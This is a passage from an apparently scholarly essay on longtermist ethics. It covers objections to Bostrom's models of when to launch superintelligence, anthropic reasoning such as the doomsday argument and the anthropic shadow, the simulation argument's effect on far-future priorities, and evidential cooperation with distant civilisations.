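Other objections apply even if only existing people count and every arcane question is left out. The models treat death as the worst possible result, but several readers pointed out that a powerful AI system, or the people who control it, could keep others alive in misery. They did not consider this possibility arcane, because fates worse than death already occur. If a failed launch led to 1,400 years as bad as the years after a successful launch are good, the limit in the first model would fall from 97 per cent to about 49 per cent.

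Häggström adds that the models measure people's well-being and mostly ignore what they want. He expects that the average person would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of a thousand years, though he has no survey to support this. Separately, he argues that nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom does not discuss consent.

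The first model also leaves out how benefits and harms are distributed. In a footnote, Bostrom lets x stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. A reader noted that killing 97 per cent of people to give the other 3 per cent very long lives would then score the same as a 97 per cent risk of killing everyone. Bostrom answered that the model shows only when launching raises life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable. He added that there may be moral reasons to distinguish a lottery that kills people from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers match.

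Very few critics objected specifically to leaving out arcane considerations. One critic who did so thought we owe something to other civilisations in the cosmos, and that launching a system we probably cannot control would be an uncooperative way to join them. He took this as a strong reason to put quality before speed. Bostrom agreed that the question is important and said his own views on it are tentative. But he thought speed might matter too, because the other civilisations may not want us to end up without superintelligence.

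## Anthropic reasoning and estimates of humanity's future

In his timing models, Bostrom takes the chance of catastrophe as given and does not consider whether our place in history is evidence about it. Anthropic reasoning could change estimates of that chance. It could also change estimates of how many people will live after us, which largely determine the value of preventing extinction on the impersonal view. Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this way, and much of the disagreement is over which of two assumptions to adopt.

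### Self-sampling and self-indication

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random draw from the observers in your reference class, which is the set of observers you could in some sense have been. Under the self-indication assumption, you treat your existence as a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist.

*A Stranger Priority?*, Joseph Carlsmith's (2022) Oxford thesis on anthropics, simulations and infinite ethics, tests both assumptions on imaginary coin tosses. In one of them, God creates ten people whichever way a fair coin lands. On heads, one person gets a red jacket and nine get blue ones. On tails, all ten get red. You wake up in a red jacket, which was ten times as likely on tails, so both assumptions lower the probability of heads from 1/2 to 1/11.

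The self-sampling and self-indication assumptions conflict when a coin toss decides how many people exist. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates one person on heads or a million on tails, all in identical rooms, and you wake up in one of them. Self-sampling leaves the probability of heads at one half, because everyone wakes up in a room like yours either way. Self-indication lowers it to about one in a million, because tails produces a million times as many people in your position.

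Carlsmith also states the two rules as formulas. Each multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by a number, then rescales the results to add up to one. For self-indication, the number is n, the count of observers who would share your exact evidence if the hypothesis were true. For self-sampling, it is n/r, where r is the size of the reference class.

### The doomsday argument

Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live, and that you initially give each future a probability of one half. Roughly 100 billion humans have been born so far, so your birth rank (your place in the order of all human births) is near 100 billion. If your reference class is all humans, self-sampling gives you a 1 in 200 billion chance of having exactly that rank in the smaller future, and a 1 in 200 trillion chance in the larger one. Your rank is therefore 1,000 times more likely in the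 smaller future, which lowers the probability of the larger future from 1/2 to 1/1,001.

Carlsmith's version of the doomsday argument starts with a 90 per cent chance of the larger future and reduces it to about 0.9 per cent. At today's rate of roughly 130 million births a year, the smaller future would end in under 800 years.

Self-indication cancels the argument. The larger future contains 1,000 times as many humans, so your existence favours it by 1,000 to 1. Your birth rank then favours the smaller future by the same factor, which returns the probability to one half. Carlsmith thinks it is simpler to say that there was never anything to cancel, since each future contains only one person with your exact evidence.

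The table shows how this affects the case for longtermism. The last column gives the value of a policy that raises the probability of the larger future, before any anthropic update, from 50 to 51 per cent.

| Assumption | Probability of the larger future | Expected number of humans ever | Extra humans expected from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-indication | 1/2 | 100 trillion | 2 trillion |
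| Self-sampling | 1/1,001 | 400 billion | 8 billion |
| Equal confidence in both | about 1/4 | 50 trillion | 1 trillion |

Self-sampling makes the policy about 250 times less valuable. Assuming a larger future would barely raise that value because, as Carlsmith points out, the larger a future is, the more self-sampling lowers its probability. If the larger future held 200 quadrillion people instead of 200 trillion, the policy would still add only about 8 billion, roughly as many as are alive today. Future generations would still matter a great deal, but longtermists could no longer appeal to astronomical numbers to justify prioritising tiny reductions in extinction risk.

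The last row averages the results of the two assumptions. Carlsmith mentions this as a naive way to handle uncertainty about which is right, and warns that the proper method may be more complicated. If averaging is roughly correct, even someone 90 per cent confident in self-sampling would value the policy at about 200 billion people. In that case, the doomsday argument removes the astronomical numbers only for people who are almost certain of self-sampling.

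One version of self-sampling counts moments of experience instead of people. It would also lower the probability of the 1,400-year lives in Bostrom's timing models, since most human experience would lie in the future if people lived that long.

### Presumptuous philosophers and swerving boulders

The main objection to self-indication is that it makes people far too confident about matters they have not investigated. In an example Carlsmith discusses, scientists are about to test two theories of the universe, one with a trillion observers and one with a trillion trillion, and the evidence so far favours neither. A philosopher who accepts self-indication tells them the test is unnecessary, because the second theory is already a trillion times more likely. If an experiment then favours the first theory by a thousand to one, she still considers the second far more likely.

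Carlsmith accepts that this is a bad result, but he argues that self-sampling is just as presumptuous. If we knew the Earth was at the centre of the universe, and the theories differed only in how many observers lived further out, self-sampling would make us equally sure of the smaller universe. The doomsday argument leads to the same kind of confidence about the future.

Another problem with self-sampling is that nobody can say what belongs in the reference class. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates one human and nine chimpanzees if it lands heads, or ten humans if it lands tails. You are human. The probability of heads is 1/11 if chimpanzees are in your reference class and 1/2 if they are not. Similarly, the doomsday argument could fail if most people in the larger future are digital copies of human brains and such copies are outside the reference class. Carlsmith considers it ad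 hoc to choose a reference class because it avoids the argument's conclusion, and he sees self-indication's lack of a reference class as an advantage.

He finds another consequence of self-sampling even worse. In the example, a boulder is rolling towards a puppy, and you are the only person in existence. You firmly resolve to press a button that will create a trillion people unless the boulder swerves. If it doesn't swerve, you will be the first of a trillion people. Under self-sampling, that is extremely improbable, so you should expect the boulder to swerve even though your resolution has no effect on its path.

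Carlsmith concludes that self-indication is the better of the two assumptions, but using it still changes the ordinary estimate of our prospects. We see no sign of aliens, so at least one step between lifeless matter and a civilisation that settles space must be very hard. If that step comes after our stage, many civilisations get this far and then fail, whereas few get this far if it comes earlier. Self-indication favours a later step because that implies more observers like us, so it produces a doomsday argument of its own. It also favours worlds full of simulated people like us, and it seems to imply certainty that the universe is infinite, at which point its formula breaks down. Carlsmith therefore advises caution in applying it to the real world.

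Others have still drawn practical conclusions from the doomsday argument, though different versions can lead to different priorities. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) uses one version to put the annual risk of global catastrophe above 0.2 per cent, and denies that favouring larger populations escapes the argument. At exactly 0.2 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe would be about 82 per cent over a century and 14 per cent over a thousand years. *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* presents a version that applies to civilisations throughout the universe. It gives us reason to worry more about dangers that all civilisations share, but not about those peculiar to us. For example, we should worry more that supernovas in general are deadlier than we believe, but not that a particular nearby star will explode.

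### Earth's survival and particle colliders

Anthropic reasoning has entered at least one practical risk assessment. Fears that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, might destroy the Earth led physicists to write a detailed safety report. They considered three dangers:

- a black hole that would swallow the planet;
- a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert ordinary matter into a strange form;
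- vacuum decay, in which space drops to a lower-energy state and the destruction spreads at the speed of light.

The physicists concluded that if such disasters were possible, natural events such as cosmic ray collisions would almost certainly trigger them before the collider did. The survival of life on Earth for nearly 4 billion years may also seem to show that these disasters must be extremely rare.

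In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, the extended version of a note in *Nature*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argue that our survival so far is false reassurance because of the observation selection effect. Even if vacuum decay typically sterilised each region of space every 10,000 years, the few observers lucky enough to have escaped would still find no such catastrophe in their past.

They therefore looked for evidence that is not guaranteed by our own survival. For black holes and strangelets, they could use other planets and stars. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed in 4.6 billion years, and many stars are more than 10 billion years old. If planets and stars were often destroyed in this way, we would probably still be here to notice. Vacuum decay needs a different test, because it would reach us at the same moment as any light that could have warned us.

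For this they used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were frequent, few regions of space would survive long enough to form planets so late, and most observers would live on older planets. Let f(t) be the rate at which habitable planets form at time t, and τ the average time between catastrophes. The formation dates that observers see are then distributed in proportion to

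f(t) × e^(−t/τ).

The smaller τ, the average time between catastrophes, is, the less likely an observer is to live on a planet as young as ours. Tegmark and Bostrom calculate that τ is more than 2.5 billion years with 95 per cent confidence, and more than 1.1 billion years with 99.9 per cent confidence. They round this to at most one catastrophe per billion years. The Brookhaven report suggested that natural events would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators, so Tegmark and Bostrom put the annual risk from accelerators below one in a trillion. They note that their bound does not cover dangers that arise only with technology, such as nuclear war or engineered microorganisms.

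The physicist Adrian Kent, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, objects that the Earth's formation date gives no information about most of these hazards. A planet that forms late, for example, was not exposed to asteroids before it existed. The objection is weakest for vacuum decay, which would also stop new planets from forming. In their extended version, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent and others for spotting loopholes and base their final figure on vacuum decay alone.

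Kent also disputes the inference from natural events to accelerators. He says that, on sufficiently conservative assumptions, the Brookhaven analysis shows only that the risk from accelerators is less than a tenth of the natural risk, not a thousandth, which would put the bound at 10⁻¹⁰ a year. He adds that even 10⁻¹² is not clearly reassuring, since the loss would include all future generations. At 10⁻¹² a year, the expected annual loss is 0.008 lives if only the 8 billion people alive today count, but 10,000 if the future could hold 10¹⁶ lives. The choice of whose interests count therefore matters far more here than the anthropic correction.

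### The anthropic shadow

Some kinds of disaster could kill everyone but usually don't, so they leave traces that we can count. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that estimates based on these counts systematically understate the risk of catastrophes that are incompatible with the existence of observers. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) had made a similar point about events like the supervolcanic eruption at Toba.

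In one example, a supervolcano has a 50 per cent chance of erupting in each period, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving each eruption. Each period then has a 5 per cent chance of an eruption that humanity survives, and a 55 per cent chance of passing without a fatal eruption. Survivors should therefore expect eruptions in about 1 period in 11 of their past, which understates the true rate by a factor of 5.5.

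Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but rejects the conclusion that people who observe a rate of 1 in 11 should multiply it by 5.5. These people also know that they have survived, which is strong evidence that eruptions are rare.

A small calculation shows how the two effects cancel. Suppose a civilisation looks back on 11 periods, finds one eruption, and asks whether the true rate is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11 per period. Survival through all 11 periods favours the lower rate by about 280 to 1. Given survival, finding one eruption favours the higher rate by about 4 to 1. Together they favour the lower rate by about 72 to 1, the same ratio as for a coin of unknown bias that lands heads once in 11 tosses.

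Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who would have existed whatever happened on Earth. Nobody would tell her to distrust Earth's geological record on the ground that she could not have seen a fatal eruption. Jack, who lives on Earth, has the same record. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason for this to affect their estimates of how often volcanoes erupt. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post, also disputes the effect but calls the case extremely uncertain.

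The answer still depends on which of the two assumptions we make. Self-indication supports Thomas's answer, because there will be more people in Jack's position if eruptions are rare. Self-sampling can support the opposite answer if there are so many planets that life survives on some of them whatever the eruption rate, and if observers take billions of years to evolve anywhere. Every observer would then look back on a long past without a fatal eruption, so nobody could learn from such a past how lucky they were. Thomas thinks that in normal situations we should match our confidence to the known chances, but he expects this to be controversial.

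Adjusting the record of asteroid impacts to account for our own survival is less routine than correcting a telephone poll for leaving out people without telephones. A pollster learns nothing about those people from the fact that everyone in the sample has a telephone, but our survival may itself be evidence about how often planets like ours suffer fatal impacts.

### The most influential century

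Our place in history also bears on whether altruists should spend their money now. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we live during "the hinge of history", because humanity's new powers make the next few centuries its most dangerous and decisive. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, William MacAskill (2020) argues that our era is very unlikely to be so influential.

If humanity lasts for 10,000 centuries and we ignore everything we know about our own, the prior probability that ours is the most influential is 1 in 10,000. To reach even odds, we would need evidence about 10,000 times as likely in the most influential century as in an ordinary one. If a later century is likely to offer better opportunities, altruists may do more good by saving money and building up knowledge than by spending everything now.

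But the prior is only a starting point, and we know a good deal about our century, including that it comes early and that people in it have acquired the means to destroy themselves. An early generation can prevent all later ones from existing, which no later generation can do to those before it, so giving every century the same prior is questionable. Strong evidence is also more common than it sounds. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely unlikely beforehand, but we believe it as soon as we see the cards.

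Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, criticises MacAskill's arguments and says that MacAskill's definition of an influential time is ambiguous. An era might be influential because what happens in it determines the rest of history, or because one additional donor could change a great deal. The distinction matters in practice because an era in which catastrophe was almost unavoidable would be influential in the first sense but not in the second.

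The same low prior that supports saving for later generations can also support doubt that there will be many of them. In an earlier paper, *Doomsday rings twice* (2019), Mogensen considers people who are convinced that our era is a crucial juncture. If humanity has a vast future, their view implies that we are among the most important people who will ever live, which seems very improbable. If humanity dies out soon, there is no such coincidence, so they should become more confident that it will. Mogensen argues that this reasoning avoids the crucial flaw in the original doomsday argument, but that we need not accept its conclusion.

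### What a policy analysis can use

The most secure anthropic method is to look for evidence we could have observed whether or not the disaster had happened, as Tegmark and Bostrom do with other planets and stars. A policy analysis can use such evidence without choosing between self-sampling and self-indication.

When our own survival is all we have to go on, analysts can calculate the risk with or without counting that survival as evidence. For vacuum decay, Tegmark and Bostrom treat the Earth as a typical planet among those with observers, much as self-sampling would, and find an average interval between events of at least 2.5 billion years at 95 per cent confidence. Thomas counts survival as evidence and gets 4.5 billion. The two figures differ by less than a factor of two, which is too little to affect any plausible decision.

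Estimates of natural extinction risk for our species are more sensitive to anthropic corrections. Thomas reworks a 2019 study by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall, who take *Homo sapiens* to be about 200,000 years old. Survival for that long favours an annual extinction risk of 1 in 100 million over one of 1 in 14,000 by a factor of a million. If our species needed nearly all of those years to produce anyone who could study its past, the kind of correction Thomas rejects would make this record almost worthless as evidence. Analysts who rely on the record should therefore say that they count survival as evidence. They shouldn't routinely multiply risks by 5.5 or a similar factor.

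The doomsday argument is a poor basis for a main estimate, since it depends on the self-sampling assumption and on a reference class that nobody knows how to choose. But an analyst who multiplies a small reduction in extinction risk by trillions of future lives has in effect assumed that the argument fails, and should say so. The expectation that most civilisations fail after reaching our stage depends just as heavily on the self-indication assumption. MacAskill's low prior that our century is special is a good reason to require strong evidence for that claim, but it does not determine how much a government should spend now and how much it should save.

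## The simulation argument and the value of long-term projects

In his simulation argument of 2003, Bostrom drew another conclusion about our future from our place among observers. He argued that at least one of three claims is true:

- humanity will very probably die out before it reaches technological maturity;
- technologically mature civilisations almost never run many simulations of their own history;
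- we are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

The argument doesn't establish which of the three claims is true. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, gives the third, that we are almost certainly living in a simulation, a "substantial probability" and declines to name a figure, though Carlsmith notes that Bostrom put it at around 20 per cent in 2008. If the third claim is true, a project meant to help people a billion years from now might have nobody to help, because the simulation could end long before then.

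### From most observers to us

Bostrom assumes that a simulated person could be conscious and that a mature civilisation would have enormous computing power. He estimates, as Carlsmith sets out, that simulating all human mental history so far would take at most about 10³⁶ operations, and that a computer with the mass of a planet could perform 10⁴² operations a second. One such computer could simulate a million human histories every second. Unless very few civilisations reached this stage or wanted to simulate their past, simulated people with experiences like ours would vastly outnumber unsimulated ones.

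The next step applies this claim about most observers to us. If a fraction x of people with experiences like ours live in simulations, and nothing in our experiences suggests which group we belong to, our confidence that we are simulated should be x. Carlsmith gives an example in which ten people wake up in white rooms, and nine of them are simulated. Each has a different number from 1 to 10 written on one hand, assigned at random. You see a 3. A simulated person was exactly as likely to get that number as an unsimulated one, so you should be 90 per cent confident that you are simulated. Carlsmith thinks the details of our lives, such as which books are on our shelves, are no better evidence of whether we are simulated than the 3 is.

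People often reply that we could be an early generation, with all the simulations still to come. Bostrom agrees that this is possible. But if most people with experiences like ours were simulated, and they all made the same guess, most would be wrong.

### Doubts about the evidence

The estimates of computing power rely on physics that we learned in this world. If this world is a simulation, they may not apply to the world that contains the computer running it. Bostrom answers that if we are in a simulation, the third claim is true, and if we are not, our physics is sound and the argument still holds.

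Some philosophers would still ignore an argument that undermines its own evidence. In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, Saad (2023) compares such an argument to a mountain climber's suspicion that lack of oxygen has impaired her thinking. Her suspicion casts doubt on the reasoning that led to it, but she would be foolish to dismiss it for that reason.

A more awkward objection is that Bostrom trusts some of our scientific beliefs and not others. Simulators would probably leave out distant stars and the inside of the Earth to save computing power. Someone who knew that the stars were real would therefore have good evidence that they were not living in such a simulation. Our evidence that the stars are real seems at least as good as our evidence about what a planet-sized computer could do, so it is unclear why we should doubt only our evidence about the stars.

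Carlsmith thinks Bostrom may be able to answer this, but prefers a version of the argument that doesn't use the estimates. Its only claim is that you can't be confident both that nearly everyone with experiences like yours is simulated and that you are an exception. Suppose you think it 20 per cent likely that simulated people outnumber unsimulated ones by 999,999 to 1. Then the probability that they do and that you are unsimulated can be at most one in five million.

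One could resist even this version by claiming that someone who sees real stars has evidence that someone with the same experiences who sees fake ones lacks. Carlsmith accepts that some theories of knowledge allow this. But if you learned that aliens had been removing most people's brains in their sleep and keeping them in vats, you would no longer be sure that you had hands, however real they looked. Learning that most people like you are simulated should have a similar effect.

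The astrophysicist Franco Vazza also raised an objection from physics, arguing in a 2025 manuscript that it is nearly impossible that we live in a simulation. According to Bostrom, Vazza assumes that a simulation would have to be complete. Bostrom replies that simulators need to supply only what the people inside will notice, much as a computer game draws only what the player can see. Complete simulations might be possible too, but ones that need less computing power would be far more numerous. This is a reasonable answer to an objection about computing power, but it makes the problem about the stars worse, because the more a simulation leaves out, the more of our astronomy is false inside it. Carlsmith's version is safer here because it doesn't rely on our physics.

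All versions of the simulation argument assume that software can be conscious. Saad gives about a 60 per cent probability that large simulations with conscious minds will become feasible, provided technological progress does not halt in the next century. Anyone who is sure such simulations are impossible can reject the simulation hypothesis outright, since we are conscious.

### Shutdown and the far future

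A simulated world probably has a short future. Simulating a civilisation that builds planet-sized computers would take at least one planet-sized computer for each one the civilisation builds, and the simulators could end the simulation long before then. As Saad points out, even a small constant risk of shutdown reduces the expected value of distant events much more than the value of near ones. If the risk is 0.1 per cent a year, the chance that the simulation is still running is about 37 per cent after 1,000 years and about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000 years.

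On its own, though, this makes little difference to a ranking of priorities. Someone who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that we are simulated needs to reduce the expected value of the far future by a fifth at most. If the far future previously mattered 10³⁰ times as much as the present, it still matters at least 8 × 10²⁹ times as much.

Carlsmith points out that the other 80 per cent is affected too, because if we are not simulated, simulated people like us are almost certainly rare. One possible reason is that civilisations seldom become advanced enough to create them. A longtermist can still hope for a vast future, but only one in which hardly anybody simulates people like us.

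### Counting every copy

The simulation argument has a much larger effect if short-lived simulations contain copies of us who make the same decisions we do. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, recommends thinking of yourself as all your copies at once. If you decide to help a neighbour, every copy helps a neighbour in its own world.

Suppose there are n simulated copies of you for each original. A long-term project is worth L, but only for the original, because the simulations end too soon. Short-term help is worth S for the original and for every copy, so the long-term project is better only if L is greater than (n + 1)S. If L is a million times S, the long-term project is about 1,000 times better when n is 1,000, but short-term help is ten times better when n is 10 million.

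You get the same answer if you think of yourself as just one of the copies and don't know which. Your chance of being the original is 1/(n + 1), so the long-term project is worth L/(n + 1) in expectation and short-term help is worth S.

The two methods can disagree when n is uncertain. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that no simulations exist and a 50 per cent chance that n is 10 million. A person who considers only herself, and leaves those odds unchanged, has at least an even chance of being the original. She values the long-term project at about 500,000 times S, so it easily wins. Counting all the copies, the project is worth a million times S, but short-term help is worth about five million times S. (Self-indication gives the second answer even to someone who considers only herself, because it raises the probability that the simulations exist.)

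This is why Tomasik rejects a common defence of long-term projects, which is that we should act as if we were not in a simulation because the stakes are astronomical only in that case. If our copies all make the same choice, short-term help also has astronomical stakes.

### A larger future also means more copies

It might seem that a large enough future would always make the long-term project better. But a civilisation with a thousand times as much computing power could also run a thousand times as many simulations of people like us. L and n then grow together, and the comparison hardly changes. Tomasik expresses the ratio of long-term to short-term value as

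T × D / (E/N + F).

Here N is the total amount of experience in an average civilisation's future, weighted by complexity, and E is the amount on Earth in the next century or two. F is the share of future experience that belongs to simulations of planets at roughly our stage. T is how much more it matters to influence a unit of future experience than a unit of present experience, and D is a discount for how hard it is to do good so far ahead. As N grows, E/N shrinks towards zero, and the ratio approaches T × D / F, which doesn't depend on the size of the future.

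Tomasik's own values are rough guesses:

- D is one in a thousand. He might be 75 per cent confident that an action will reduce wild animal populations in the short term, but only about 53 per cent confident that an attempt to improve the far future will help and not harm. This accounts for a factor of ten. The other factor of 100 reflects the chance that later generations, or AI systems, will undo what we achieve.
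- T is 10,000. This would be right if 0.01 per cent of future experience were 100 million times as intense as ours.
- F is one in a million. He supposes that one part in 10,000 of future experience goes to simulations of the past, and that 1 per cent of those cover the period just before a civilisation settles space.

With these values, far-future work is 10 million times as valuable as short-term help. If N is also 10³⁰ times E, there are about 10²⁴ simulated copies for every original. The table shows how the result depends on the inputs.

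| Assumptions | Value of far-future work relative to short-term help |
|---|---|
| Tomasik's T and D, but no simulations of people like us | 10³¹ |
| Tomasik's values | 10 million |
| His T and D, with F at its maximum of 1 | 10 |
| His D and F, with T reduced to 1 | 1,000 |
| His D, with T at 1 and F at one in a hundred | 0.1 |

Simulations thus reduce the advantage of far-future work by a factor of 10²⁴ without reversing the ranking. Tomasik stresses how little anyone knows about F, which he thinks could be close to 1 or below 10⁻¹⁵. But F cannot exceed 1, so with his values for T and D, far-future work is at least ten times as valuable as short-term help, however common simulations are. Short-term help can be more valuable only if T is lower or the discount for uncertainty is heavier.

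The result also depends on the kind of long-term project. Tomasik mainly wants to reduce suffering, and his example of far-future work is persuading people that it would be wrong to simulate ecosystems full of suffering animals. Later generations could easily abandon that view. He accepts that preventing extinction may deserve a smaller discount because it is less vulnerable to changes in values. Without the factor-of-100 discount for the chance that the work is undone, the ratio would be a billion.

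### Objections to the calculation

Tomasik's argument doesn't require near-certainty that simulations are common. If there is only a 1 per cent chance that they are, the ratio rises from 10 million to about a billion, which is still tiny compared with 10³¹. To keep the figure of 10³¹, you would have to be almost certain that hardly any simulations exist. If they are rare because nearly all civilisations die out first, our own far future is probably small too.

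Some simulations might last for billions of years, so long-term projects inside them could succeed. Tomasik expects short simulations to be far more common, partly because many of them can run on the computing power that one long simulation needs. He also points out that a civilisation cannot simulate more experience than its computers can produce, so simulated futures probably matter less in total than unsimulated ones.

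A deeper disagreement is whether duplicates matter. If a million identical copies of a good deed are worth little more than one, simulations add little to the value of short-term help. The far future would probably contain a greater variety of minds, so discounting duplicates would reduce its value less. Tomasik replies, using an argument from Bostrom, that in an infinite universe every possible human experience probably occurs somewhere whatever we do, so if extra instances of an experience did not matter, there would be no point in relieving anyone's pain. He admits that people who still discount duplicates may not find his calculation convincing.

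Tomasik is more worried about side effects. One of his examples of short-term help is replacing lawns with gravel so that fewer insects live and suffer there. But if we are simulated, reducing the number of animals may free computing power, which the simulators could use to run more Earths. A 10 per cent reduction in wildlife could then lead to 10 per cent more simulations, and almost as much suffering as before. He thinks this is unlikely to cancel the benefit entirely, because simulators may need only so many Earths, and some of the computing power goes to things like weather rather than animals.

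He responds to the complaint that all this is too weird by saying that the usual case for prioritising the far future already involves influencing the computations of a superintelligence spread across many galaxies. This is a fair reply to longtermists who accept that case, but not to people who reject both arguments.

### Rival advice

Bostrom thinks we should behave roughly the same whether or not we are simulated. He recommends brushing your teeth, getting enough sleep and being kind to people and animals. This advice assumes that ordinary causes and effects hold inside the simulation and that any special reasons to act differently are weak or cancel out. He makes an exception for superintelligence, because he thinks simulations could plausibly affect both what such a system does and how we should create it. His advice on everyday conduct therefore doesn't justify leaving simulations out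 of a study of when to launch a superintelligence.

The economist Robin Hanson's 2001 paper "How to Live in a Simulation" recommends larger changes. If few simulations last through all of human history, he argues, we should care less about the future and live more for today. He adds, in a passage Tomasik quotes, that we might have less reason to help the poor in Ethiopia, because there may be no Ethiopia in our simulation. Saad also cites Hanson on the danger that the simulators will lose interest in us, which would give us a reason to keep them entertained. This advice assumes that the simulation is small or short, and that the simulators are watching and respond to what we do. Bostrom thinks Hanson's points may be sound but are weak.

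Preston Greene, a philosopher, warns against experiments that could reveal whether we are simulated. As Bostrom explains it, simulators might be studying how unsimulated civilisations develop. If we found proof that we were simulated, our history would diverge from theirs, and the simulation might no longer be worth running. Greene has in mind tests like the one physicists have suggested, which would look for signs of a grid underlying space in the paths of high-energy cosmic rays. Greene has to assume that the simulators want a faithful copy of history, that they would let us discover the truth, and that they would respond by ending the simulation instead of editing our memories. Bostrom agrees that we probably shouldn't run a test that could settle the question, but he doubts that we could design one, since the simulators could fake the results. He thinks philosophical arguments are safe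 because unsimulated people would come up with them too.

Saad suggests that simulators might also end a simulation that uses too much computing power, contains too much suffering or is about to produce a superintelligence. Avoiding these triggers could require much greater sacrifices than cancelling an experiment, and could reduce one risk while increasing another. For example, a superintelligence might make shutdown more likely but protect us from other catastrophes.

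Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory, also thinks of himself as all his copies. In 2010, he suggested acting mostly as if his unsimulated copy were the only one, but he now gives about equal weight to influencing the world through his simulated copies and through his unsimulated one. One reason is that other universes may have far more computing power than ours. Another is that humanity seems to be handling the arrival of advanced AI badly, which makes the unsimulated future less promising. He writes partly for possible simulators, in the hope that his ideas will interest or benefit them. This assumes that some of them pay attention and have aims worth serving. Tomasik doubts that we can help simulators much in this way, since one simulation among many may matter as little to them as a single answer in a survey of 5,000 people.

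These recommendations partly conflict. Entertaining the simulators makes sense if they want a show, but it could be a mistake if they want an accurate record of history. Hanson and Tomasik both shift attention towards the near term. Hanson's reasoning favours the people around us, whereas Tomasik expects many simulations to include all the world's people and animals. Greene wants to preserve whatever future we have, but doing so is worth much less if the simulation will end soon anyway. Bostrom's everyday advice is compatible with Greene's, and probably with Dai's, since writing philosophy should not make our history diverge from that of unsimulated people.

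There is more agreement about which way simulations shift priorities. They usually reduce the advantage of far-future projects, and on Tomasik's figures they reduce it enormously without eliminating it. An analyst who prefers a long-term project because it is ten times better than the alternative should therefore check whether the comparison includes simulated copies. If the claimed advantage is a factor of 10³⁰, the project may well remain the better choice, but the number is not credible unless it is almost certain that such copies are rare or don't count.

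## Trade and cooperation with civilisations we cannot contact

Tomasik's way of counting copies assumes that if you help a neighbour, your simulated copies help theirs, even though you have no causal effect on them. The same idea might apply to beings who are not your copies and live too far away for any signal from Earth ever to reach them. Some researchers conclude that we should promote the aims of distant civilisations as well as our own, because if we do, that is evidence that they do the same for us.

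### Newcomb's problem and games against copies

In Newcomb's problem, a choice seems to matter for something it cannot affect. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. Yesterday a very reliable predictor put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Jack Spencer, reviewing the essay collection *Newcomb's Problem*, calls this case fantastical, but thinks realistic versions might arise in elections and monetary policy.

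According to causal decision theory, you should do whatever you expect to have the best effects. The million is already in the box or it isn't, so taking both boxes leaves you $1,000 better off either way. According to evidential decision theory, you should choose the act with the highest expected value given that you perform it. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, taking one box is worth $990,000 in expectation and taking both is worth $11,000. On this theory, taking one box is better whenever her accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent.

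Most specialists side with the causal theory. In *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 73 per cent of the 48 decision theorists who answered would take both boxes and 21 per cent only one. Philosophers in general were more evenly split, at 39 to 31 per cent in favour of both boxes. According to *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), writers in this debate often leave their key concepts vague or undefined.

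The two theories also conflict in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, but everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) adapts a version by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter in which twenty players choose without communicating. Cooperating earns each of the other players $2, and defecting earns the player herself $5. Everyone earns $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect.

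Now suppose the other 19 players are exact copies of you in identical circumstances. Defecting still earns you $5 more whatever the others do, so a causal reasoner defects. An evidential reasoner expects the copies to do whatever she does, so she compares the $38 she gets if everyone cooperates with the $5 she gets if everyone defects, and cooperates. Evidential theory also favours cooperating with imperfect copies if her choice to cooperate, compared with defecting, is evidence that each of them is more likely to cooperate by more than about 13 percentage points.

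No experiment can settle who is right. If you cooperate with your copies and collect $38, a causal decision theorist will say that your copies would have cooperated anyway, and that you could have had $43 by not cooperating.

### A compromise between two values

Suppose N agents in different parts of the universe reason alike and face similar choices. Half of them value A and half value B, and each cares about its own value wherever in the universe it is realised. An agent that serves only its own value adds 3 units to it, whereas a compromise adds 2 units to each value. A causal reasoner who values A compares 3 units of A with 2 and declines to compromise. If every agent does this, each value receives 3 units from N/2 agents, or 1.5N in total. If every agent compromises, each value receives 2 units from all N agents, or 2N in total.

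This is an example of evidential cooperation in large worlds, and the large world matters because it makes up for weak correlation. Let q be the amount by which your compromising raises the probability that each other agent compromises. Your own compromise costs A one unit. Each of the others who values A also costs it one unit by compromising, but each who values B adds two. The expected gain for A is therefore about

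qN/2 − 1,

which is positive if q is greater than 2/N. With a billion agents, q only has to exceed two in a billion.

If your cooperation makes each of a billion agents one percentage point more likely to cooperate, and they decide mostly independently, you can be almost certain of around 10 million more cooperators. So the argument does not rely on a small chance of a large payoff, as Oesterheld points out. It is uncertain, however, whether such correlations exist.

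It also matters how common each value is. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, shows that you should weight your gain when agents with other values compromise by how common you think those agents are, and your loss when agents like you compromise by how common you think agents like you are. In the example, if a share s of the agents value B, the compromise benefits A when 2s > 1 − s, so more than a third of the agents must value B.

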